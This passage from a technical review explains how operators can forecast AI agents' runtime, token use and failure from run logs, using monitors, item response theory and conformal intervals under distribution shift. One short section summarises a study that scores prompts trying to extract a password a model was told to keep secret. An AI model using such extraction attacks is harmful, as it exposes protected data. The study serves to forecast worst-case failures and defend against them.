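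A simpler rule assumes that a run will continue at its average pace so far, so a run that is a quarter done after 10 minutes should take 40 minutes in total. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, uses this rule but shows no estimate until a run is 10% done. It measures progress mainly by counting subtasks, so one unusually long subtask at the end will make the estimate far too short.

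### Serving speed, tool waits and queues

Runtime is harder to forecast than token use because it depends on conditions outside the run. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models an agent's time as the sum of the delay before the first token, the number of output tokens divided by generation speed, and the time its tools take. For example, if each call in a 20-call run has a two-second delay, 300 tokens of output at 60 tokens per second, and a three-second tool call, the run takes 200 seconds. If the provider's speed drops to 30 tokens per second, it takes 300 seconds.

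No single rate converts tokens to minutes, because the share of time spent on tools varies too much. In the developers' sessions recorded by Zhu and colleagues, tools took 59.8% of the time between a request and its completion. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), which measured benchmark runs, the model took 71% to 98%. Real projects probably have slower builds and tests than benchmarks. *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counts the time to start the agent and its isolated workspace, which was 31% to 48% of the total. An operator who reuses a running workspace would avoid much of that time, so forecasts based on a log that includes it would be too long.

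A few tool calls take very long in web browsing, as in coding. On a benchmark in *SPORK* (2026), the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one in 20 took 70 seconds or more. If call times were independent, a run with 20 calls would have a 64% chance of at least one wait that long.

Queues on the provider's machines can matter as much as the work itself. *LADS* (2026) changed only how a server schedules agents that return with a tool result, and the average time on the same 16 recorded tasks fell from 156.6 seconds to 77.3. Much of the gain came from a shorter wait after each tool call, which fell from 5.5 seconds to under a hundredth of a second. The scheduler in *Chimera* (2026) predicts how much output each job has left and serves the job with the least first. This cuts the average wait but can leave long jobs waiting longer.

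An operator can't see the provider's queue, but a log that records a time for each call shows the queue's effects. It therefore makes sense to forecast the number of calls and tokens from the whole log, and the seconds per call from the last hour or so. Times from another machine are a poor substitute. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a benchmark of app development, treats its clock times as comparable only within one environment, because they depend on the hardware and the load on the build server. It also warns that an agent that fails early looks fast, which is another reason to time successes and failures separately.

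## Tests of models that forecast failure

An operator can forecast failure before a run starts, using the record of the task and the agent, or during the run, using what the agent has done so far. Forecasts made before a run are often good. Forecasts made during a run have high published scores, but much of their accuracy comes from identifying hard tasks.

### Failure rates from a few attempts

Suppose an agent has succeeded in three of four runs of a task, or 75%, and succeeds on 60% of similar tasks. Four runs are too few to trust on their own, so a better estimate lies between the two figures. The operator can get one by adding imaginary runs with a 60% success rate. Adding ten, six of them successes, gives (3 + 6) / (4 + 10), or 64%. With no real runs the estimate would be 60%, and with 30 successes in 40 runs it would be 72%.

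The right number of imaginary runs is the variance between runs of one task divided by the variance between the true success rates of tasks in the class. Ten is right when about 9% of the total variance lies between tasks. In one log that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyzed, about 70% of the variance lay between model-task pairs, which implies adding less than half a run and would leave the estimate at 74%. That log mixed 17 models and ten kinds of work, so an operator with a narrower class should give the average more weight.

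### The difficulty of untried tasks

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Applied to agents, its simplest formula is

success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher, and an 88% chance when it is two units higher. Fitting the formula to a table of which agents solved which tasks estimates each agent's ability and each task's difficulty, even if the agents attempted different tasks.

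The formula alone can't score a task that no agent has tried. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model that predicts difficulty from the task's description, code, tests and reference solution. Its inputs include a language model's ratings of the task, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. On held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.718 from using each agent's average success rate for every task and 0.945 from using difficulties fitted to the actual results. Operators rarely have a reference solution, and forecasts from the description alone had an AUROC of 0.786. When a whole benchmark was held out, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.74, still above the baselines of 0.57 and 0.64.

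These scores overstate how well the forecasts distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, because a forecast can also score well by identifying which agents are better. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) showed this in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, using 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. A forecast that gave every task the same difficulty still had an AUROC of 0.715. For an operator with a single agent, the same forecast would have an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

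Krsteski and Meyer measured how well predicted difficulties ranked the tasks within a benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from that benchmark and 0.225 when it didn't. In a variant of the test, the model picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time, or 60% on an unseen benchmark. These predictions are accurate enough to sort a long queue roughly, but an operator would learn more about a task's difficulty by running it once or twice.

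A large gap between predicted and observed difficulty can also be a sign that the task is broken, so it's worth checking the test before blaming the agent. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of 138 frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One flawed task was predicted to be about average in difficulty, but agents solved it only 9% of the time.

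### Pooled and within-task AUROC

Monitors forecast failure while a run is in progress, and published ones often have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues asked how much of this performance comes from detecting runs that are going badly and how much from recognizing hard tasks. They give an example of two bug-fixing tasks, one solved in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten. A forecaster that knew only each task's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.90 across both tasks but 0.50, the same as chance, within each task.

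The overall figure is the pooled AUROC. It compares every failed run with every successful one, so it is a weighted average of two parts:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × between-task

Here w is the share of comparisons in which both runs come from the same model-task pair. The example has ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 comparisons. Nine fall within each task, so w is 0.18. Of the other 82, the forecaster gets 81 right and is wrong only when it compares the easy task's failure with the hard task's success. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, or 0.90.

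As the number of tasks grows, w, the weight of same-task comparisons in pooled AUROC, shrinks toward zero. In a log of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, it was 0.00068. If a monitor went from chance to perfect at ranking runs of the same task and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by 0.0003. Pooled AUROC therefore can't show whether a monitor detects that a run is going wrong.

### What a run in progress reveals

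Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated both kinds of AUROC on public logs with repeated attempts:

| Log | Runs | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 coding tasks | Three Llama 3 models |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 coding tasks | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 tasks in ten fields | 17 models |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 coding tasks | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B |

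They trained simple predictors on the opening turns of each run, using signs such as errors, repetition, message lengths and the choice of tools. The tests always used tasks that were absent from the training data. On the SWE-agent log, the results were:

| Information | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
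| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate only, no view of the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The signal grew as runs went on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the growth did not come only from short runs dropping out. On the SWE-rebench log, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first 20 turns, although pooled AUROC was about 0.66.

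The difference may come from the models, since failures seem harder to foresee in stronger ones. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose (a correlation of −0.66), from 0.83 for the weakest model to below 0.50 for the two strongest. These figures are rough because the log has only about 60 same-task comparisons per model, but the Llama models differed in the same direction, with 0.64 for the smallest and 0.57 for the largest after ten turns. Perhaps weak agents fail visibly, for example by repeating a broken command, while strong agents fail by writing a plausible but wrong fix, though the study didn't test this.

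More elaborate monitors did little better. EarlyEval, a published monitor, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC stayed below 0.58 even at the end of the run. Predictions from the models' internal activations early in a run scored about 0.51. For Laguna-XS.2, the experiment could reliably have detected a score of about 0.55, so a strong early signal is unlikely, though a small one may exist.

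A model's past results on a task predicted failure much better than the current run did. On LiveClawBench, the model's failure rate on its other runs of the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894 and a Brier score of 0.103. That rate usually came from just two runs, because the log has only about three per model-task pair. The whole current run alone gave an AUROC of 0.726 and a Brier score of 0.211. Using both raised the AUROC to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103.

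Some monitors also look better than they are because of when researchers test them. Testing a monitor 25% of the way through a run requires knowing how long the run will last, and length is related to failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a monitor called Automata. It scored 0.63 at the 25% mark, but 0.57 when tested after a fixed number of turns that showed it about as much of the run. Predicting failure from final length alone, which an operator can't know in advance, scored 0.61. A fair test runs the monitor after a fixed number of turns, tokens or minutes.

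### Monitors with better information

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, obtained far higher within-task scores by learning from earlier runs of the same task. They collected 50 runs of each task and converted each action and response from the environment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a classifier on about 33 of a task's runs and used it to predict the outcomes of the others. Across three benchmarks and three models, the best classifiers had within-task AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.95.

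Those scores are for complete runs, so they show that a run's outcome can be identified from its full record, but not that it could have been predicted earlier. Gill and colleagues also trained a version for runs in progress, which makes no prediction until its confidence passes a threshold. On customer-service tasks with a strict threshold, it ended 45% of runs early, which saved 20% of all steps, and 84% of its predictions for those runs were right. On a benchmark of medical diagnosis, its predictions were close to chance.

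The savings would be smaller for an operator, because the system also ended runs that it predicted would succeed. Ending those runs early makes sense when training a model, where only the predicted outcome matters, but an operator needs the finished work. The method also needs labelled successes and failures from the same task, about four of each in the standard setup, and it transferred poorly to new benchmarks. It would suit a job that runs every night and sometimes fails.

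Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, counted loops, repeated actions and errors in 2,183 web agent runs by five models. They also asked the agent several times at each step what it intended to do, and measured how consistent the answers were. Together these signals predicted failure with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.85, depending on the model and the set of websites.

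Pan and colleagues used a different target. They had a language model find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and counted only the steps from that error onward as failing. Their monitor therefore estimates whether a run has already gone wrong. This should be easier than predicting a future failure, and is arguably more useful to an operator deciding whether to step in. The scores pool different tasks, so they don't show how well the monitor would tell a failing run from a successful one on the same task.

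### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested how useful the forecasts are under a fixed token budget by replaying recorded runs. At each turn, a policy picked a task, drew one of its recorded runs at random and subtracted the tokens that run had used from the budget. If the run had succeeded, the task left the queue. The score was the number of different tasks solved before the tokens ran out.

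Choosing which tasks to attempt first made a large difference. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 53 of the 500 tasks when it took them in turn. It solved 167 when they were ranked by another model's success rate divided by the average number of tokens per run, and 173 when they were ranked by Qwen's own success rates, which an operator couldn't know in advance.

Stopping runs early didn't increase the number of tasks solved. In a test on 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2, Automata stopped runs after five turns if they looked likely to fail. This solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks well, and no more than taking them in turn. Combining early stopping with a good choice of tasks solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than the good choice alone, a difference within the margin of error.

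In simulations of monitors with different accuracy, with a budget of 10 million tokens, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 before stopping runs helped. With 5 million, it needed about 0.93. The real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 at that stage. On the SWE-rebench log, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. This is probably because a good ranking already fills a small budget with tasks that mostly succeed, leaving few failing runs to stop.

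Several features of the replay limit what an operator can conclude from it:

- **Skipped tasks.** The score rewards leaving hard tasks until last, or never doing them. An operator who needs all twenty tasks done can use the ranking to order the queue, but not to shorten it.
- **Known costs.** The rankings used each task's average cost over all its recorded runs, and a new task has no such record.
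- **Perfect tests.** A solved task left the queue immediately, which requires a test that recognizes success.
- **Early stopping only.** The monitor acted at turn five, when the signal is weak, and the replay couldn't try out other responses, such as giving the agent advice or reusing its partial work.

The accounting did favor stopping in one respect, since a stopped run cost only the tokens it had used up to then.

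### What later stopping can save

A monitor that waits longer before raising an alarm can save tokens. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a monitor that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on final outcomes, the number of tests that the agent's unfinished fixes already passed, and pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. The monitor raised no alarm in the first 20 steps. They set its threshold so that it would stop about 5% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

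On 100 held-out coding tasks, using the monitor saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens across four agents, even though it had been trained on only one of them. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 10% to 12%. An operator could therefore get more than half the monitor's savings from a well-chosen step limit.

The monitor stopped 13.4% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs, and about a quarter of those would have succeeded, so the success rate would fall from 66.6% to about 63.4%. Total tokens fell by 20.4%, so the tokens used per solved task still fell by about 16%. Stopping runs early is therefore worthwhile for an operator who has too few tokens to run every task, but not if losing a success is much worse than spending the tokens for a run.

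This monitor also seems to rely heavily on identifying hard tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed the agent's recent steps from its input, it still caught 22.8% of the failing runs, compared with 30.5% when those steps were included. The reason for an alarm hardly matters for saving tokens, because stopping a run on a hopeless task is just as useful as stopping one that has gone wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested restarting the runs that their monitor stopped, using a looser threshold set to stop about 25% of would-be successes. Restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Giving the new run the old run's code changes, to use or ignore, raised it to 71.8% but used 43.8% more tokens than running without a monitor. They didn't compare this with spending the same tokens on complete second attempts, so it isn't clear that the monitor was necessary.

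### Interventions that lower success

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested using failure forecasts to correct runs rather than stop them. The forecasts came from a critic model whose AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the conversation. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, even the best variant lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5%. GLM-4.7's rate stayed the same or fell by up to 4 points.

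Whether intervening helps depends on three rates. If p is the failure rate without the critic, r is the share of failures that intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins, then

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention helps only if the failure rate p is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failures it rescues and d is the share of successes it ruins. In a pilot with 50 household tasks in a text-based simulation, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. Intervention should therefore have raised the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically reliable gain was 2.8 points.

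Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before turning on a critic. This is a good idea, but 50 tasks may be too few. An agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks, so the 56% is very uncertain. Chance also inflates both r and d, because some tasks would have changed outcome on a second attempt even without the critic. A pilot should include repeated runs without the critic to measure how often this happens.

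The critic's 0.94 pools 1,372 steps from just 21 test tasks, so it may largely reflect which of those tasks were hard. But better prediction wouldn't have changed much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would add 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running every task twice and always keeping the better result would add 7 to 11 points, but it doubles the cost and requires a way to tell which result is better.

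Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. A simple rule that allowed interventions only after step five did about as well as the critic at its best threshold, but both did worse than not intervening at all.

### Confidence at the end of a run

Agents' own confidence also becomes informative late. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer difficult research questions by searching the web, and asked them at every step how confident they were. At the last step, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any measure based on the probabilities of the model's words exceeded 0.60. The halfway point is known only once a run has ended, so 0.60 may overstate how well these measures would forecast failure during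 a run.

Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and the average run had 8.5 such phrases. An agent that doubts its current line of search may drop it and find the answer elsewhere, while a confident agent may be searching in the wrong place. Confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome before the last change of direction and more closely related afterward. In their experiments, retrying runs that ended with low confidence worked better than intervening partway through.

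The 0.85 pools different questions, so some of it probably reflects how hard they were. This doesn't matter to an operator who has twenty finished results and time to check five, because they are also comparing different tasks. But agents' stated confidence can be far too high, as it was for Kaddour and colleagues' agents. Final confidence is therefore useful for deciding what to check first, but converting it to a probability requires past results.

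### Which signal supports which decision

The best response to a likely failure depends on its cause. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three causes. If the task is too hard for any available model, the operator should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one may succeed. If the model can do the task but this run went wrong, a retry may work.

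Current monitors can't distinguish these cases. Shi and Assunção trained predictors similar to those of Wang and colleagues on single runs by seven models on 500 coding tasks, without showing the predictors the task description or the model's name. The predictors had a pooled AUROC of about 0.62, while predicting failure from the share of 16 other models that had failed the same task gave 0.92. Adding a predictor's score to a forecast based on the task's difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably improve the forecast.

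Their results also suggest that choosing a different model for each task is rarely worthwhile. A router trained to pick the best model for each new task beat the best single model by only 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The best single model solved 76.8% of the tasks, while 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven models. Extra attempts can produce such a gap even when one model is better at every task. For example, if model A succeeds on 70% of attempts at every task and model B on 60%, at least one of them succeeds 88% of the time, but at least one of two attempts by A succeeds 91% of the time. These were all coding tasks, and models may differ more across other kinds of work.

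Taken together, the tests support a different signal for each decision:

| Decision | Most useful signal |
|---|---|
| Accept a result | A test of the work, or final confidence if there is no test |
| Route a task to a model | Each model's success rate on that kind of work |
| Budget tokens and order the queue | The task's own success rate, or its predicted difficulty if it is new |
| Stop a run | A step limit, or a monitor that acts late and has passed a trial on the operator's own runs |
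| Ask a person | Repeated failures, preferably by more than one model |

The decision to stop is the only one that depends on the run in progress, and it has the weakest evidence. The case for asking a person is clearer, because 45% of all failures in Shi and Assunção's data were on 64 tasks that none of the seven models solved. Switching between those models couldn't have helped with these tasks.

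An operator should check finished work when the expected time lost to a missed failure is greater than the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always finds any failure, while a missed failure wastes two hours. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of failure is above 10/120, or about 8%. If an agent fails 30% of the time, the operator should check everything unless a calibrated forecast can identify the results whose risk is below 8%.

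## Forecasting after the model or the tasks change

Every forecast from a log assumes that future runs will resemble the logged ones. This assumption fails when the provider releases a new model, the operator adds a tool, or a second team starts sending tasks to the same agent. Statisticians call this kind of change a distribution shift, and the remedy depends on what changed.

### Three kinds of change

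The mix of tasks can change while the agent stays the same. Suppose a log has 90 bug fixes, which took 10 minutes on average, and 10 migrations of code to a new framework, which took an hour on average. The overall average is 15 minutes, so 20 tasks with the same mix, run one after another, would take five hours. If half of the next 20 tasks are migrations instead, and each kind of task still takes as long on average, the overall average rises to 35 minutes and the total to 11 hours 40 minutes.

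A new model, harness or tool can change how long the same tasks take and how often they fail. When it does, the old averages for bug fixes and migrations are wrong, and knowing the mix of tasks doesn't correct them.

The definition of success can also change. If the operator adds a stricter test, work that would have passed last month may now fail. The operator can often relabel old runs by applying the new test to their stored results. A lower time limit is just as easy to account for if the agent doesn't adjust its work to the limit, because successes that took longer than the new limit become failures. Raising the limit is harder to account for, because the log doesn't show how runs stopped at the old limit would have ended (they are censored).

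| Change | What the log shows before any outcomes |
|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | The change and its size, from the task descriptions |
| Model, harness or tool | That something changed, if the log has version fields, but not the effect |
| Test or time limit | The change, if the log has these settings, and often its effect on old runs |

Providers can also alter a model without changing its name. A forecaster can detect a change in serving speed within a few calls, but needs the outcomes of runs to detect a change in success rate.

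Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured changes in the mix of prompts from text alone, using a million chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Their main similarity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts but 0.05 between prompts from different places. They also trained small models on one set of prompts and tested them on another. These models lost 73% of comparisons, on average, with models trained on the second set, and 88% when the second set came from a different group of users. The data were chats, not agent tasks, but the results suggest that opening an agent to a new team may change the mix of tasks more than several months of use by the same people.

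### Transfer tests of token forecasts

*TokenCast* has the widest set of tests on changed conditions. Each row of the table gives the trained forecaster's error divided by a simpler forecaster's error, so a value below 1 means the trained forecaster was better. The history median here is computed from runs of the new model or harness.

| What changed | What is forecast | Compared with | No new runs | 20 new tasks |
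|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of work | One call | Self-forecast | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| Field of work | Rest of the run | Self-forecast | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| Model | One call | History median | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Harness | Whole run | History median | 1.04 | Not tested |
| Harness | Rest of the run | History median | 0.96 | Not tested |
| Reasoning turned off | Rest of the run | Self-forecast | 0.68 | 0.63 |
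| Longer tasks | Whole run | Self-forecast | 0.88 | Not tested |
| Longer tasks | Rest of the run | Self-forecast | 0.73 | Not tested |

For the first two rows, the researchers held out one of ten fields of work at a time. Without any runs from the new field, the trained forecaster was clearly worse than asking the agent. With ten tasks from that field, it was better, with ratios of 0.86 and 0.91. An operator who starts a new kind of work could therefore use the agent's own estimates for the first ten tasks or so and then switch to the forecaster. This applies only to forecasts during a run, because before a run the two methods were about equally accurate even on familiar kinds of task.

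The figures for a new model overstate how useful the forecasts are to an operator, because they cover a single call whose input is already known. For output tokens over the rest of the run, the error was 1.01 to 1.07 times that of the history median with up to 20 tasks from the new model. The ratio fell to 0.98 only when all the available tasks were used for training. The old models' runs still helped somewhat. A forecaster trained on only three of the new model's tasks had a ratio of 1.22, and adding the old runs improved single-call forecasts when three to ten new tasks were available.

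Changing the harness removed nearly all of the trained forecaster's advantage. When tested on the same OpenHands runs, a forecaster trained on other OpenHands runs had ratios of 0.83 before the start and 0.75 during the run, while one trained on runs from DeepSeek's harness had ratios of 1.04 and 0.96. Success seems to carry over better between harnesses, since agents with the same model in different harnesses had the same outcome on most coding tasks in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data. The harness affects how much text goes into the conversation, so it may well change cost more than success.

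Milder changes reduced accuracy less. Turning off GPT-5.4's reasoning cut the median run from 273,000 tokens to 238,000, but a forecaster trained on runs with reasoning on predicted the remaining tokens as accurately as one trained on runs with it off. Training only on shorter tasks raised the error on the longest ones by 7% to 8%, compared with training on tasks of all lengths. All of these tests used token forecasts, and there seem to be no equivalent tests for runtime.

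### Borrowing another model's success rates

Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. On 500 coding tasks with ten attempts each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.863 between the per-task success rates of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B. One model's rates therefore account for about three quarters of the variation in the other's.

In another log, using rates from other models gave worse results than using no prior rates. The researchers used results from three Llama 3 models in the SWE-agent harness to choose tasks for Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands. With a budget of 2 million tokens, this solved 46.1 tasks on average, compared with 52.5 for the same method starting with no information about the tasks. The Llama models had failed 83% of their runs and Qwen3-Coder failed 52%, so the old results may have led the method to avoid tasks that Qwen3-Coder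 could solve. The change of harness may also have contributed.

A high correlation does not measure the overall level. If a new model succeeded 20 percentage points more often on every task, the correlation would be perfect, but every borrowed forecast would be 20 points too low. Keeping the old ranking of tasks and estimating the new level separately is safer. In item response theory, this means keeping each task's difficulty and refitting only the agent's ability. If ability rises by one unit, tasks with old success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% get forecasts of 40%, 73% and 92%. A handful of new runs can give a rough estimate of the new ability, but the method assumes that the upgrade helps about equally on every task. Its forecasts would be wrong for a new model that is better at coding but worse at using a browser.

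### Kinds of task missing from the log

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) studied forecasts of the worst case instead of the average. They gave a small language model a password and instructions never to reveal it. They scored 44 prompts by the probability that the model would reveal the password, fitted a line to the highest scores, and extended the line to predict the highest score among 891 new prompts.

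When the 44 prompts came only from the mildest family and the 891 from the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error about doubled. Schwarzer and Niekum then trained the model itself to make such forecasts accurate, using sets of prompts that differed in the same way. This training divided the squared error by 58.7, close to the factor of 60.6 without the shift. The error therefore remained larger with the shift, and few operators can retrain their agent. But the method needed only examples from the new conditions, with no description of how they differed from the old ones.

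Their main experiment also shows that a small log can easily miss a rare kind of task. About one prompt in 300 was an especially effective attack. A random set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Similarly, if about one task in 300 takes an agent ten hours, a log of 44 runs will probably contain no such task.

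### Discounting old runs

An upgrade rarely makes the whole log worthless. Suppose the old model succeeded in 80 of 100 runs and the new one in 3 of its first 6, on similar tasks. The operator can count each old run as a fraction w of a new one:

forecast = (1 + 80w + 3) / (2 + 100w + 6)

The 1 and the 2 come from a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely before the first run. This prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed runs.

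| Weight of an old run | Forecast | 95% range for the new model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 70% to 85% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 44% to 86% |
| 0 | 50% | 18% to 82% |

If the operator gives the hundred old runs full weight, the six new runs barely affect the forecast, and its narrow range is justified only if the upgrade changed nothing. Giving the old runs no weight would discard all hundred on the basis of six new ones. Those six are only weak evidence of a decline, because an agent that still succeeded 80% of the time would have three or fewer successes in six runs about 10% of the time.

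The right weight depends on how much success rates usually change between versions. If p is the old success rate, n the number of old runs, and s the standard deviation of the change between versions, the old log is worth about

p(1 − p) / (s² + p(1 − p)/n)

new runs. If upgrades typically move the success rate by 10 points, the 100 old runs are worth about 14 new ones. The weight is then 0.14 and the forecast 69%. If upgrades typically move it by only 3 points, the old log is worth 64 runs and the forecast is 77%.

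A hierarchical model does this calculation for all versions at once. It treats each version's success rate as a draw from a common distribution, estimates from the log how widely the versions differ, and pulls versions with few runs toward the average. It also allows for chance differences. If two versions both have a true success rate of 80% and 100 runs each, their observed rates will typically differ by 5 or 6 points, so a change of that size between past versions is little evidence of a real difference. The model assumes that the next upgrade will resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful when an operator switches from a small model to a much larger one. If upgrades have usually raised the success rate, the forecast should start above the old rate.

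An operator who doesn't want to fit such a model can test several weights on past upgrades. For each upgrade, the operator forecasts the later runs using weights of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and keeps the weight with the best Brier score. Guessing the weight can give worse results than ignoring the old runs, as happened when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the same kind of formula with a weight of 0.5 for the Llama results.

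Different parts of the log also need different weights. After an upgrade, the old ranking of tasks by difficulty may still be useful even if the old figures for seconds per call are not. If conditions drift gradually, the operator can multiply every old weight by, say, 0.95 after each new run, so that the log never carries more total weight than 20 new runs. On the supercomputers that Tsafrir and colleagues studied, using only the last one or two jobs worked best.

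### Reweighting for a new mix of tasks

If only the mix of tasks has changed, every old run is still valid, but some kinds of task need to count more. Each run's weight is its kind's share of the new queue divided by that kind's share of the log. In the earlier example, each migration gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each bug fix gets 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The weighted average runtime is 35 minutes.

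Reweighting works only if migrations in the new queue resemble the logged ones and every kind of task in the queue also appears in the log. If the log contains no migrations, reweighting can't make up for their absence.

When new tasks differ from old ones in many ways at once, the operator can use a classifier to set the weights. The operator trains it to tell new task descriptions from old ones, then gives each old run a weight of q/(1 − q), where q is the classifier's probability that the run's task is new. A run with q = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with q = 0.2 gets 0.25. Training uses only task descriptions, not outcomes, so the operator can do this before any of the new tasks have run.

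In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) applied such weights to split conformal prediction, which builds intervals from past errors. Each past error counts in proportion to its weight. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of wing noise, changing the mix of test conditions between the past data and the new data. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the new outcomes. Coverage rose to 90.8% with the correct weights and 91.0% with weights from a classifier. Weighting did little harm when the mix hadn't changed.

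But reweighting makes a log less informative. A common formula for its effective size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, which gives 36 for the 100 runs in the example. Tibshirani and colleagues found that coverage varied more between samples with weighting than without it, and that the smaller effective size fully explained the difference.

The method may give no finite upper bound when the log has few examples of a kind of task. To represent the new task, it adds an outcome worse than any in the log, with the same weight as each logged task of that kind. Suppose three of 19 past runs are migrations, but half of the tasks in the new queue are. A new migration then has 14% of the total weight, more than the 10% that a 90% upper bound can leave out, so there is no finite bound. With five migrations among the 19, its share falls to 9% and the bound becomes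 finite. The lack of a bound in the first case is sensible, since three runs give little evidence of how badly a forecast can miss.

Stricter guarantees can require far more data. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one rare group becomes 21 times as common while almost everything else stays the same. The log's effective size falls by only about a sixth under the usual formula, but by a factor of 21 under any guarantee that scales with the largest weight.

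Weights can also depend on the outcome. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) distinguishes a change in the mix of cases from label shift, in which outcomes become more or less frequent but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. An outage might cause label shift if it makes more runs crash without changing what a crashed run looks like. To set the weights, the operator would first need to estimate how often each outcome now occurs.

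### Intervals that adjust after each run

Weights based on tasks don't help when the agent has changed. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that works for any kind of change in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after a hit. For 90% intervals, the rule is

next a = a + γ × (0.10 − miss)

Here a is the miss rate allowed for the next interval, γ is the step size, and "miss" is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise. With a step size of 0.02, a miss lowers a from 0.10 to 0.082 and a hit raises it to 0.102, so nine hits cancel one miss. If an upgrade makes the agent slower and five runs in a row exceed their upper bounds, a falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and the next interval is built for 99% coverage. After a sixth miss, a is below zero and the next interval is unbounded.

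Because an unlimited interval can't miss, a never falls below −0.02. The number of misses can therefore exceed 10% of runs by at most six, however the agent or the tasks change. That means at most 16 misses in the first 100 runs and 106 in the first 1,000. No other method here gives as strong a guarantee with so few assumptions, but the guarantee applies to the whole series of runs, not to any particular run. All six extra misses could come in the week after an upgrade, when the operator most needs good forecasts.

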